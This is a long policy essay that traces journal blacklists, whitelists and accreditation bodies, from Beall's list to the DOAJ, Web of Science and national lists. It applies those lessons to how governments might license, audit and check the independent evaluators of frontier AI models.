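In January 2012 Jeffrey Beall launched a blog with one list of publishers and another of standalone journals. Forero, Oermann and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Effects of "Predatory" Journals on Global Health Research*, report that he had named 18 publishers in 2010. By January 2017 he had named 1,155 publishers and 1,294 standalone journals.

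Beall published his criteria, and *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (Strinzel, Severin and colleagues, 2019) counts 54 of them. Some were simple to check, such as whether the editorial board had at least four members. Others required judgment, such as whether a publisher spent enough on preventing misconduct by authors. He applied them himself, unpaid and often starting at four in the morning, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Why Beall’s blacklist of predatory journals died*. He kept his reasons for particular listings confidential, because they often came from researchers who feared retaliation.

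From March 2013, publishers could appeal their inclusion on Beall's list. Hughes describes the appeals board from the inside in *Peer-reviewing the Publishers*. He believes Beall set it up because a Canadian publisher had threatened to sue him and wanted $10,000. Beall accepted all four people who applied to join. They examined each publisher's website and arguments, then advised Beall, who made the decision. The publishers never learned who the board members were.

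The board considered 19 appeals in a little over three years and advised against most of them. Some were easy to decide, such as the appeal from a journal that named Tony Montana, the gangster in the film *Scarface*, as editor of its Arabic section. Others were much less clear. The members could find no major problem with an African publisher of more than 100 journals, but they thought its scholarship poor and recommended keeping it on the list. Hughes once voted to keep a publisher listed "pending further information", and later conceded that he had presumed it guilty.

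### Why Beall stopped

In May 2013 OMICS, a large publisher on the list, threatened to sue Beall for $1 billion. Other publishers e-mailed complaints to senior officials at his university. Beall thought they hoped the officials would silence him to stop the e-mails.

The most effective complaint came from Frontiers, the Swiss publisher. Beall listed it in October 2015, citing "wide disapproval from scientists". Two months later, Frontiers' executive editor, Frederick Fenter, flew to Denver to urge the university to punish Beall. About a year after that, the university opened a research misconduct case against Beall, and he took down the list almost immediately. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the case lasted seven months and ended with "no findings".

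Beall says he acted under intense pressure from his employer and feared for his job. The university told Times Higher Education that it knew of nobody there who had asked him to close the site, and that his work on publishers had never put his tenured post at risk (*Journals blacklist creator blames university for website closure*, 2017). His direct supervisor also denied pressing him to stop (*Open access, power, and privilege*, C&RL News).

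According to the Chronicle, the misconduct case could have led to the professor's dismissal. Someone facing that doesn't need to be asked, and it may well be true that nobody did ask. Because one person ran the list, Frontiers only had to make it too risky for him, and never had to prove that its listing was wrong.

### Early warnings and unfair listings

The best argument for the list is that it identified bad publishers before anyone with more authority acted. OMICS was already on it in May 2013, more than three years before the US government sued the company. In Bohannon's sting, 82% of the listed publishers that reached a decision accepted his fake paper. Watson (2017), in *Beall's list of predatory open access journals*, valued the list as an easy way to check the many invitations from unknown publishers.

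The list's effect on authors is less certain. Šamárek and Martinek cite a 2023 analysis of publication data suggesting that people may have overestimated how much a listing deterred submissions. This would make sense if many authors who published in predatory journals already knew the journals were predatory.

Critics objected most to the secrecy. LSE Impact Blog's *Blacklists are technically infeasible, practically unreliable and unethical. Period* (2017) says that Beall seems to have properly documented only a small percentage of the publishers he listed. His reason for secrecy was good, but readers couldn't tell a listing based on six detailed complaints from one based on a bad impression. In *Format Aside*, Olivarez, Bales and colleagues had three people independently apply his criteria to library science journals, including subscription journals, and concluded that the criteria were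 subjective.

Critics also thought the list was unfair to small publishers outside the West. *After Beall’s ‘List of predatory publishers’* describes many journals that fall between fraudulent and sound, including some that struggle with publishing technology, English or finding reviewers. Strinzel and colleagues add that new journals in poorer countries may be unable to afford the association memberships that a blacklist treats as a sign of good standing. A commentary from the Library Publishing Coalition, *Predatory publishing global south perspective*, objects that one man's definition of predatory publishing still shapes the debate.

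Beall's views made these complaints harder to answer. He covered only open access publishers and wrote that predatory publishers were the biggest threat to science since the Inquisition. A critic of author fees can still judge a journal fairly, but a publisher he lists has little reason to believe he did so when he is the only judge and keeps his reasons private.

### What the lists measure

Strinzel and colleagues compared two blacklists with two whitelists as they stood in December 2018. The blacklists were an updated copy of Beall's and one sold by Cabells. The whitelists were the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) and a second Cabells product. They also sorted 198 separate criteria by subject and by how easily an outsider could verify them.

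| List | Journals | Criteria about peer review | Criteria that one source can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's (updated copy) | 1,404 | 10.5% | 31% |
| Cabells' blacklist | 10,671 | 7.9% | 35% |
| DOAJ | 12,357 | 10.0% | 77% |
| Cabells' whitelist | 11,057 | 21.1% | 47% |

Only 234 journals appeared on both blacklists, partly because Beall's journal list left out titles whose publisher he had already named. Publishers overlapped far more, with 296 on both lists, or 63% of those Cabells had blacklisted. Strinzel and colleagues suspect that Cabells used Beall's list as a source. If so, Cabells' list doesn't independently confirm Beall's.

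The DOAJ, a whitelist, included 41 journals from Beall's list and 37 from Cabells' blacklist. Six journals were on all three. Frontiers was on Beall's list and in the DOAJ, and Insight Medical Publishing, part of OMICS, was on all three lists. Such overlaps can occur when a blacklist includes a legitimate journal, a whitelist includes a fraudulent one, or a journal changes after being listed. Strinzel and colleagues also think some journals belong in a grey zone.

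Apart from Cabells' whitelist, the lists had few criteria about peer review. A third of Beall's criteria and 41% of those on Cabells' blacklist concerned business practices, such as spam or a false address. This is probably because peer review is harder to verify. Of the 54 criteria about transparency, 48 could be verified from one source without judgement, while 13 of the 23 about peer review needed a subjective opinion. A compiler who worries about lawsuits will prefer criteria that anyone can confirm, but a dishonest journal can satisfy many of these by improving its website.

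### Beall's successors

Cabells launched its blacklist in June 2017. It had hoped to offer the list free, as Beall had done with the one he compiled in his own time, but found that it couldn't afford to. Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Predatory publishing lists*, report that Cabells now uses 74 criteria and sells access only to institutions, so a researcher whose university doesn't subscribe can't consult the list.

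The people who rely on the warnings pay for them, which gives Cabells a better incentive than taking money from journals would. But a university can count the titles on the list more easily than it can check whether each one belongs there. Cabells therefore has more reason to add entries than to remove them, and the duplicates that the Belgian monitoring centre ECOOM found are the kind of fault one would expect.

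Beall's own list survives in copies. A postdoctoral researcher at a European university put one online and stayed anonymous for fear of the same threats. He warned that he would have little time to maintain it. By December 2024 the updated list included 1,362 publishers, only 157 more than Strinzel and colleagues had counted six years earlier. Anonymity makes a volunteer hard to sue, but it also prevents anyone from questioning him about his judgement or conflicts of interest.

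The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, began publishing China's early-warning list of journals in 2020. The February 2024 edition named 24 journals. A powerful institution's list can have more effect than a volunteer's, even if it is much shorter, and some journals have lost papers after such a warning. The academy accepts appeals, but Kakamad and colleagues found no well-documented rule for removing a journal from the list.

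Of ten journal blacklists compared in a review, only one clearly explained how a journal could be removed, and four relied mainly on Beall's list. Only Kscien's list tested journals by sending them fake papers. Several of the reviewers work for Kscien, the Iraqi research organisation that publishes the list, so their praise for it deserves some caution.

#### Automated screening

Software can check far more journals than Beall could, but it has sometimes been badly wrong. Šamárek and Martinek's review, dated September 2025, describes a tool that analyses the text of journal websites. Its developers trained it on 833 links to predatory journals, mostly from copies of Beall's list, and 1,213 links to legitimate ones. In their tests, it identified 98% of the predatory journals. When other researchers tried it in 2023 on 50 elite journals chosen by the *Financial Times*, it flagged 44 as suspect.

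If all 50 were legitimate, the tool was wrong about 88% of them. The developers took most of their legitimate examples from the DOAJ, so the websites of well-known business journals may have differed from the examples used to train the software. Training on existing lists also passes on any prejudices their compilers had.

Even a much better tool would wrongly flag many legitimate journals, because most journals are legitimate. If 500 of 10,000 journals were predatory, a tool that caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag 490 predatory journals and 190 legitimate ones. More than a quarter of the flagged journals would be legitimate. A person can use such a tool to decide which journals to check first, but shouldn't publish its results as a blacklist without checking them.

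Paper mills operate across many journals, so software that assesses each journal separately will miss them. Šamárek and Martinek would rather look for suspicious connections, such as the same authors appearing together across journals or groups of papers citing one another in a circle.

### A study that used the list

Beall's list caused trouble for people who only used it as data. In *Predatory publishing in Scopus*, Macháček and Srholec (2021) searched Scopus, a large index of research papers, for 3,293 journals from the list. They found 324 and compared how often researchers in different countries published in them. The paper appeared in the Springer Nature journal *Scientometrics* in February 2021, and *Nature* covered it the next day.

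In May, Fenter wrote to the editor demanding an immediate retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers' demand* (2021). Most of his letter attacked the list as biased, unvalidated and out of date. His criticism of the data had some merit, since many listings were undocumented. But he also wrote that the list had offered no formal appeal, although Hughes's board had considered 19 appeals. The study had analysed Frontiers separately and noted that its journals were well cited.

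The journal retracted the paper that year. One objection in its *Retraction Note to: Predatory publishing in Scopus* (2022) was that the analysis covered publications in only four languages. The journal offered the researchers a chance to submit a new version, and the note records that they disagreed with the retraction. One member of the editorial board considered resigning. Some of the journal's distinguished reviewers and prize winners later protested in *Retraction of Predatory publishing in Scopus: evidence on cross-country differences lacks justification* (2023), which mentions the pressure from Frontiers.

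A weak data source is a fair reason to criticise a paper, and perhaps to correct it, but retraction was a severe remedy for a limitation that the reviewers could have seen before publication. According to iSchools' *Cross-Country Differences in Predatory Publishing*, the study appeared again in 2022, under the same title, in *Quantitative Science Studies*. The complaint therefore failed to suppress the findings, but researchers thinking of using a blacklist could see that their own papers might be retracted.

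### OMICS in court

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had powers that Beall lacked. *Predatory journals and meetings in forensic sciences* (Dinis-Oliveira, 2021) describes how the FTC sued OMICS, two related businesses and their chief executive, Srinubabu Gedela, in August 2016. In March 2019 a federal judge found that OMICS had deceived researchers about its journals and conferences, and ordered Gedela and his companies to pay $50.1 million.

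The FTC had to prove that OMICS had made false claims to its customers, which didn't require defining a predatory journal or measuring the quality of peer review. OMICS could defend itself before a judge, and the court stated its reasons in public, whereas Beall's targets had to argue with an anonymous board. The FTC named a person as well as his companies, which makes it harder to escape an order by setting up a new business.

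But the case took more than two and a half years and dealt with one publisher out of more than a thousand on Beall's list. It is also unclear how much of the $50.1 million the FTC has collected. To enforce an American judgment against an Indian businessman, the agency still has to find assets it can reach.

The same approach could work against an AI evaluator that sold reports on tests it had never run. It would be much less effective against one that ran the tests but described the results too favorably, because a court would have to decide whether a result described as "moderate" should have been called "serious".

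### Could a blacklist of AI evaluators work?

A blacklist is most useful to people facing thousands of unfamiliar names. There are only a few evaluators of frontier AI models, so a regulator could investigate each one properly. With so few, wrongly blacklisting one would also do more harm. If only two organisations could competently test a model for biological risks, blacklisting one by mistake would leave developers with a single choice.

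A suitable person to compile a blacklist of evaluators would be hard to find. Most people who can judge a frontier evaluation work for an evaluator, a developer or a foundation that funds several evaluators. If an evaluator's employee listed a rival, it would look like an attempt to take the rival's business. A developer could also lobby to have a strict evaluator listed, then use the listing to dismiss its reports.

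Confidentiality adds to the legal risk. A compiler sued for defamation might need evidence that only the developer holds to prove its accusation true. The accused evaluator might need the same evidence, and its contract could forbid it to answer. The compiler would be tempted to rely on what outsiders can see, such as conflict-of-interest policies and funding disclosures. Strinzel and colleagues found that journal lists also rely on easily visible criteria. Such criteria could miss an evaluator that has an excellent policy page but writes lenient reports.

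A disgraced evaluator might reopen under another name. That would be difficult now, because the field is small and specialists know one another, but it would become easier if new laws created a market with dozens of private verifiers. A list could name owners and directors as well as companies, as the FTC has done. Naming every employee would be unfair to junior testers who had no say in the final report.

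The biggest problem is that developers choose their evaluators. Careful authors used Beall's list to avoid bad journals, but a developer looking for an easy verdict could use a blacklist to find a lenient evaluator. Beall's list had some force because universities refused to give credit for papers in listed journals. For a blacklist of evaluators to have similar force, regulators, insurers or large customers would need to reject reports from the evaluators on it.

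### A public record of failed reports

A public record of withdrawn or contradicted reports would avoid some of these problems, because nobody would have to declare a whole organisation untrustworthy. Each entry could give the report's conclusion, the model version it covered, any later evidence that contradicted it and the evaluator's reply. The compiler could work from published documents and avoid judging motives. That would lower the legal risk, though a company could still threaten to sue.

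The entries would need to distinguish between kinds of mistake. An evaluator might report in March that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, and researchers might get the model to carry it out in June with better software. The March report could still have been honest and competent, so its entry should read differently from one for an evaluator that overlooked a successful attack in its own logs.

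Readers would also need to know how many reports each evaluator had published. Three contradicted reports out of 60 is a better record than one out of four, but even one out of four could be bad luck. If 5% of an evaluator's reports were wrong and every error came to light, there would be a 19% chance of at least one contradiction among the first four. It would be a mistake to rank evaluators on so few reports.

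Such a record would miss most of the leniency that confidentiality hides. It could even encourage evaluators to write vague reports, which are hard to contradict. It might hurt candid organisations most, as some readers thought happened to Wiley after it investigated Hindawi's papers. The compiler could reduce these problems by marking errors that evaluators found and corrected themselves, and by listing evaluators that publish no detailed reports.

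The work would be small enough for a university library or a public agency to fund without taking money from developers or evaluators. But Beall's university backing didn't keep his list online. Whoever kept the record would need a rule against removing any entry without publishing a reason, and other institutions should hold complete copies.

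## Accreditation, approved lists and licensed verifiers

An approved list requires journals to show that they are good, so its compiler doesn't have to show that any journal is bad, as the compiler of a blacklist does. This avoids much of the trouble Beall had, because a journal that fails to qualify has little to sue over. But whoever approves journals is also an evaluator and needs an income, which in publishing has come from journals, readers and governments. Several American lawmakers now want governments to license the organisations that verify AI developers' safety claims, which raises the same question of who pays the evaluator.

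### The Directory of Open Access Journals

Lund University in Sweden launched the DOAJ in 2003 with about 300 journals. For its first decade, the application form asked only a handful of questions. The weakness of this screening became clear in 2013, when almost half of the publishers in the directory that reached a decision on Bohannon's fake paper accepted it. The DOAJ then removed more than 100 journals.

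In March 2014 the Directory of Open Access Journals introduced a form with more than 50 questions and told all of its roughly 10,000 journals to reapply. In May 2016 it removed about 3,300 that had not sent a valid application by the deadline. Most of these had not responded at all, so their removal is weaker evidence of poor quality than the number suggests. Some had presumably stopped publishing, and others probably had a volunteer editor who never filled in the long form.

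The rule meant the DOAJ didn't have to prove anything about 3,300 journals, which Beall could never have done alone. The directory also lost no fees by removing them, because journals pay nothing to apply or stay listed. Libraries and universities provide much of its income, though some publishers sponsor it too.

But the new form, like most of the lists that Strinzel and colleagues compared, contained little about peer review, so it couldn't establish whether reviewers read the papers.

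### Associations funded by their members

A group of medical editors founded the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) in Britain in 1997 to discuss cases of misconduct. It now has thousands of members, mostly journals whose publishers pay the fees, and people from the industry help to govern it. When a reader complains about a member, COPE considers whether the journal followed a proper procedure, but it doesn't investigate the disputed paper. It can expel a member but rarely does, and usually tries to persuade the journal to correct the problem.

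This is reasonable for an advisory body, since an expelled journal has no further reason to follow its advice. But journals display their membership, and readers may take it as a guarantee that somebody has checked the journal's peer review.

The Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association (OASPA), which a group of publishers set up in 2008, screens applicants and also relies largely on members' fees. Three members accepted the fake paper in Bohannon's sting, so OASPA had to decide whether to give up some of those fees. In November 2013 it expelled two of the three, Dove Medical Press and Hikari, and put the third, Sage, under review for six months. It readmitted Dove in 2015.

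A body that depends on its members can still expel them. But OASPA acted after *Science* had named the journals that failed, when keeping those publishers would have embarrassed every other member. It also gave the lightest penalty to Sage, the largest of the three companies and a founder of the association. OASPA may have had good reasons for this, but outsiders cannot easily rule out favouritism. Hindawi was also a founder, and its membership did not stop paper mills from taking over its special issues.

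### Web of Science

Clarivate's editors assess journals for Web of Science against 24 quality criteria and four impact criteria. Journals don't pay to be assessed. Universities pay to search the index, so most of the index's income comes from the people who rely on Clarivate's judgement.

In early 2023 Clarivate used software to pick out more than 500 journals to review. By late March its editors had removed over 50 of them from its index, including 19 from Hindawi. The largest was MDPI's *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, which had published about 17,000 papers in 2022. At its list price of roughly 2,500 Swiss francs a paper, it could have collected more than 40 million francs that year, before discounts and waivers. With its removal the journal also lost its impact factor, and its output then collapsed.

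Clarivate's stated reason was "content relevance", meaning that the journal published too many papers outside its declared subject. An editor can check this from titles and abstracts, but proving that reviewers had been careless would have required confidential records. Clarivate may also have worried about the reviewing, but it chose a reason that was easier to defend.

Clarivate could remove a very large journal with little risk to its revenue, because no university was likely to cancel its subscription when an index of more than 20,000 journals lost one. It still acted slowly, renewing the journal's impact factor each summer through years of rapid growth. Clarivate can also penalise candour, as it did when it stopped giving eLife an impact factor.

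### Lists kept by governments

India's University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates universities, introduced an approved list of journals in 2017 because it wanted to count academics' publications in hiring and promotion decisions. The list had more than 30,000 titles. Many came from established indexes, but universities had nominated several thousand others.

In 2018, Bhushan Patwardhan and colleagues reported in *Current Science* on a random sample of the nominated journals. After excluding those also in Web of Science or Scopus, they had 1,009. About 35% of these lacked or misstated basic information, such as an address or the editors' names. Another 52% made false claims, for example about their impact factor, or had editors with poor credentials. In all, the researchers judged that about 88% could be of low quality.

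The journals had not paid the UGC for approval, but the universities that nominated them employed their authors. Universities and authors both gained if a journal was approved. Through the nominations, the evaluated parties had effectively written part of the list.

The UGC removed 4,305 titles in May 2018 and launched a stricter list, UGC-CARE, the next year. Fraudsters responded by copying the websites of approved journals and collecting fees from authors who thought the sites were genuine. In February 2025 the UGC announced the end of the list, after complaints that it was too centralised and slow to change. It gave universities suggested criteria and left the decisions to them, although their nominations had spoiled the original list.

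Finland's Publication Forum has lasted longer. It is publicly funded, and panels of researchers rate journals from 0 to 3. The ratings affect universities' budgets because the government distributes part of their funding according to what they publish. A peer-reviewed article in a level 0 journal counts a tenth as much as one in a level 1 journal.

In December 2024 the Forum announced that 271 journals, 193 from MDPI and 78 from Frontiers, would drop from level 1 to level 0. It was concerned about publishers that try to publish as much as possible while spending as little time as possible on editorial work. Both companies objected that the Forum had judged them as publishers instead of assessing each journal on its merits.

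The Forum objected to policies that a publisher sets for all its journals, such as how many special issues to run and how fast to handle papers, and it would have been odd to examine those policies 271 times. Still, the critics had a point, since some of the 271 journals surely had careful editors. The same problem would arise if an AI evaluator had one excellent team and a head office that pressed every team to keep clients happy.

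Norway's register of journals added a milder option in 2021, a "level X" for journals whose standards are in doubt. The register publishes the names of these journals while they are under review, so researchers get a warning before the final decision.

### Which gatekeepers removed journals

| Gatekeeper | Who pays it | Largest removal described here | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAJ | Mostly libraries and universities | About 3,300 journals | No valid reapplication |
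| OASPA | Mostly member publishers | Two publishers | A published sting |
| Web of Science | Subscribers | More than 50 journals | Software, then editors' checks |
| India's UGC | Government | 4,305 journals | Public criticism |
| Finland's Publication Forum | Government | 271 journals downgraded | Concern about two publishers' policies |

Funding partly explains this pattern. The gatekeepers that acted against dozens to thousands of journals did not depend on income from those journals. OASPA did, and it acted only after a famous magazine exposed a scandal. But India's list admitted thousands of bad journals even though it charged no fees, so financial independence was not enough to keep them out.

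It also helped that the reasons were hard to dispute. It is easy to establish that a journal has not submitted an application form or has accepted an absurd paper. COPE, by contrast, deals mostly with disputed cases of misconduct, where the journal can always say that it is still investigating.

Each of these gatekeepers could also remove a journal with little effect on readers, who could find similar papers in the thousands of journals still listed. A government that had licensed only three AI evaluators would find it much harder to withdraw a licence.

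The table leaves out refusals, which are less visible. The DOAJ turns down many applicants, and a strict admission policy can matter more than a strict removal policy. The table also compares only a few organisations, which differ in much more than their funding.

### Standards for AI evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, published its own standard, AEF-1. Dave and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, contingent compensation and recusal.

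Somebody still has to decide whether an evaluation met these conditions. If the Forum did this, it would, like OASPA, be judging organisations that help to run it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets some terms for external evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For its most capable models, a signatory promises to appoint qualified independent evaluators before release. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and finds nobody suitable. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

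Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with few safeguards. They may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the agreed rules. These commitments ease some of an evaluator's worries about money and retaliation, but the developer still chooses whom to appoint. It has to explain its choice to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions but keeps no list of approved evaluators. A developer that wanted an easy test would therefore need to find a lenient evaluator with the required qualifications.

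AVERI's proposals go further. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities, so that a body could qualify to audit cybersecurity without expertise in biology. They also want accreditors to enforce cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

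They would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. The government would approve its standards, giving it authority that a trade association lacks. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects firms that audit American public companies and can bar them from this work.

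The board's funding deserves copying too. Public companies pay it a compulsory fee based largely on their market value, and a federal regulator approves its budget. A company that dislikes how the board treats its auditor can't withhold the fee, whereas a publisher could cancel its COPE membership. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are. If those payments were voluntary, a developer could stop paying when the assessors criticised an auditor it liked.

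Accreditation may come too late for the first auditors that developers are required to hire. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers in a hurry will probably hire evaluators they already know.

### State laws on verifiers

Connecticut has the first American law that authorises independent verification organisations (IVOs). LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records that the governor signed it on June 2, 2026, and that only six legislators across the two chambers voted against it. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check whether AI models follow good practice in preventing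 injury, property damage, breaches of privacy and other harms.

Developers decide whether to seek verification and from whom. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs and says it takes no money from corporations, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework in which verified companies earn a "trusted seal of approval". The act doesn't specify who pays, so the developer presumably will.

The legal benefit is modest. If a model injures someone or damages property and the victim sues, the developer can show the court that an IVO had verified the model against that kind of harm. The developer loses this right if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO had required. In a case brought by the state, the verification doesn't count as evidence.

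The state's consumer protection commissioner can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval at his discretion, for example if the IVO turns out not to be independent. He can also do so if a verified model has caused the harm it was checked for and that harm exposed a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The act requires applicants to submit their conflict-of-interest policies, but it doesn't ban payment that depends on the verdict.

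The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then it may know how many companies signed up and what the IVOs charged, but probably not whether the IVOs were lenient, because serious failures may take longer to appear. The department also gets no new money under the act and has to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

California's SB 813, a failed bill that Fathom also backed, would have offered developers much more. According to AI Frontiers, they could have earned protection from tort liability (being sued for harm) by meeting standards set by a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. The attorney general could have withdrawn the accreditation. That protection would have made a certificate extremely valuable, giving developers a stronger reason both to seek verification and to look for a lenient verifier.

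Illinois requires annual audits, so it doesn't need to offer developers protection in court as an incentive. But requiring audits doesn't give anyone the power to disqualify a poor auditor. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they were following their own published safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether those frameworks were good enough.

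The bill bans contingent payment for the yearly audit and forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. It does not apply these bans to IVOs. Instead, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Extending the bans to IVOs would be easy, and their job is more sensitive than the auditor's, because judging whether a safeguard is adequate leaves more room for leniency than checking whether the developer used it.

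In other respects the July text protects IVOs well. A developer must give its IVO access to its unredacted records, and the IVO must report at least every six months. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time and describes any limits on its access. Under this bill, a developer couldn't read its private report and then leave without anyone knowing, as a company could in METR's pilot.

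| Law or bill | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays it | Who can revoke approval | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer | Not stated | Consumer protection commissioner | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | Developer | Developer | Attorney general | Shield from tort liability |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | Compliance with a legal duty |

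The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then ignored. This rewards vigilance, but an IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

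The bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse to assess a dangerous model, since losing one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But this immunity is so broad that it would also protect evaluators who had been careless.

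AVERI welcomed the bill's auditing provisions. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, called the July version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, though AVERI asked for further changes. According to BillTrack50, that version would also have overridden state laws that place new auditing duties on developers, which might have affected Illinois's law.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place. All three will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January.

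### Would competing verifiers become lenient?

These bills draw on the idea of a regulatory market, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed and Bova and colleagues modelled. Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to do the checking. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

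They argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that a detailed rule may be out of date soon after it passes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with which Ball has been affiliated, praises the FRONTIER Act for using the capacity and competitive incentives of private specialists instead of writing technical standards into law. Competing verifiers can try different methods. Fathom argues that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

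The AI Frontiers essay objects that verifiers competing for developers' business could win it by being lenient. A coalition of advocacy groups wants the government to set the standards itself. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it asked for mandatory safety standards and compulsory independent audits. FAR.AI, which could sell such audits, signed the letter.

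Connecticut's act strengthens the objection. Hadfield describes a system in which "government sets the safety outcomes", but the act asks each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets. Five approved IVOs could therefore have five different standards, and a developer could choose the easiest. The department can reject an application whose standards are too low, but to do that well it would need the kind of expertise that governments supposedly lack.

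Academic publishing already resembles a market of licensed verifiers. Journals compete for authors, and an index such as Web of Science decides which journals to recognize. This market has produced some very strict journals, as Hadfield and Ball would expect, but also Hindawi's special issues and a 17,000-paper journal that published far outside its subject, all with the index's approval.

Authors had little reason to try a journal that was hard to get into when their employer gave the same credit for any approved journal. Finland's ratings give authors there some reason to try more demanding journals.

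By the same logic, a licence that gives every IVO's certificate equal legal force would encourage developers to buy the cheapest and easiest one. A government could instead give more weight to certificates from stricter verifiers, or to deeper audits. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four "assurance levels" that describe how much an auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust. A court or regulator could use these levels to distinguish a thorough audit from a quick one, if an accreditor made sure that auditors didn't exaggerate their level.

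The power to revoke a licence can also discourage leniency, but only if verifiers expect the government to use it. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier gains $600,000 from softening a report and has a 5% chance of losing $10 million in reputation. If revocation would cost it another $10 million, it does better by being strict as long as the regulator revokes its licence in more than one in five cases of exposed leniency. If legal immunity reduced its other losses from $10 million to $7 million, the regulator would have to revoke in more than half of such cases.

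A regulator might be unable to threaten revocation credibly if there are only two or three licensed verifiers, especially if the law forbids a large developer to operate without a verifier. Revoking a verifier's license could leave the developer unable to comply through no fault of its own. The threat would be more believable if a temporary government team or another verifier could take over while the developer looked for a permanent replacement. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report on how many independent verification organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. The report would at least reveal a shortage.

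Web of Science took until 2023 to remove journals that paper mills had been exploiting since 2021. That delay caused no known deaths, but waiting for an AI verifier's work to fail "in the field" could be much worse, so the licensing body would need to check verdicts before an accident showed they were wrong. It could also make licences expire after a few years, so that verifiers had to reapply and show that their methods were still good. The DOAJ removed thousands of journals that way without having to prove any of them dishonest.

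A licensing body could easily expose AI developers' shopping for lenient verifiers. When an American public company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the departing auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could follow the same rule, extended to verifiers they approached but did not hire. A developer that had tried four verifiers before finding a friendly one would have to disclose this, and the rule would do little harm to a developer whose first verifier was too busy.

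## Checking evaluators with planted cases, second reviews and open reports

A licensing body can punish a lenient evaluator only after learning that one of the evaluator's verdicts was wrong. It can learn this by giving the evaluator a case with a known answer, having someone else repeat the work, or making the evaluator publish enough for outsiders to check the verdict. Each method raises *q*, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality.

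A few planted cases could be enough to deter leniency. The hypothetical evaluator has a 5% chance of exposure when it softens a report, and leniency stops being profitable at 6%. If the licensing body planted one in every 95 of the flawed models the evaluator examined, and always caught leniency on those, the chance of exposure would reach 6%. This works only if the evaluator can't tell which models are planted and the licensing body publishes the failures, because a private reprimand does little harm to a reputation.

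### A fake editor applies to 360 journals

Bohannon used a fake paper to test which journals would accept bad science. Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues tested whether journals would appoint an unqualified editor, and reported the results in *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (2017). In 2015 they invented a scientist called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud") and applied on her behalf to join editorial boards. Her CV listed no journal articles and no experience as a reviewer, and the publishers of her supposed books did not exist.

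Two postgraduates who didn't know the purpose of the study picked 120 English-language journals in her field from each of three lists: Beall's list, the DOAJ and Journal Citation Reports (JCR), which covers journals with an official impact factor. The researchers sent each journal one application and recorded replies for six months. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| List | Appointed her | Replied without an offer | No reply |
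|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| DOAJ | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| JCR | 0 | 48 | 72 |

Some journals appointed her within hours, and four made her editor-in-chief straight away. At least a dozen asked her for money or suggested ways to make money. One wanted a $750 subscription fee, which it later cut to $650, and another offered her 30% of the revenue she brought in if she started a new journal. These journals wanted an editor who would find paying authors, much as Hindawi's guest editors did.

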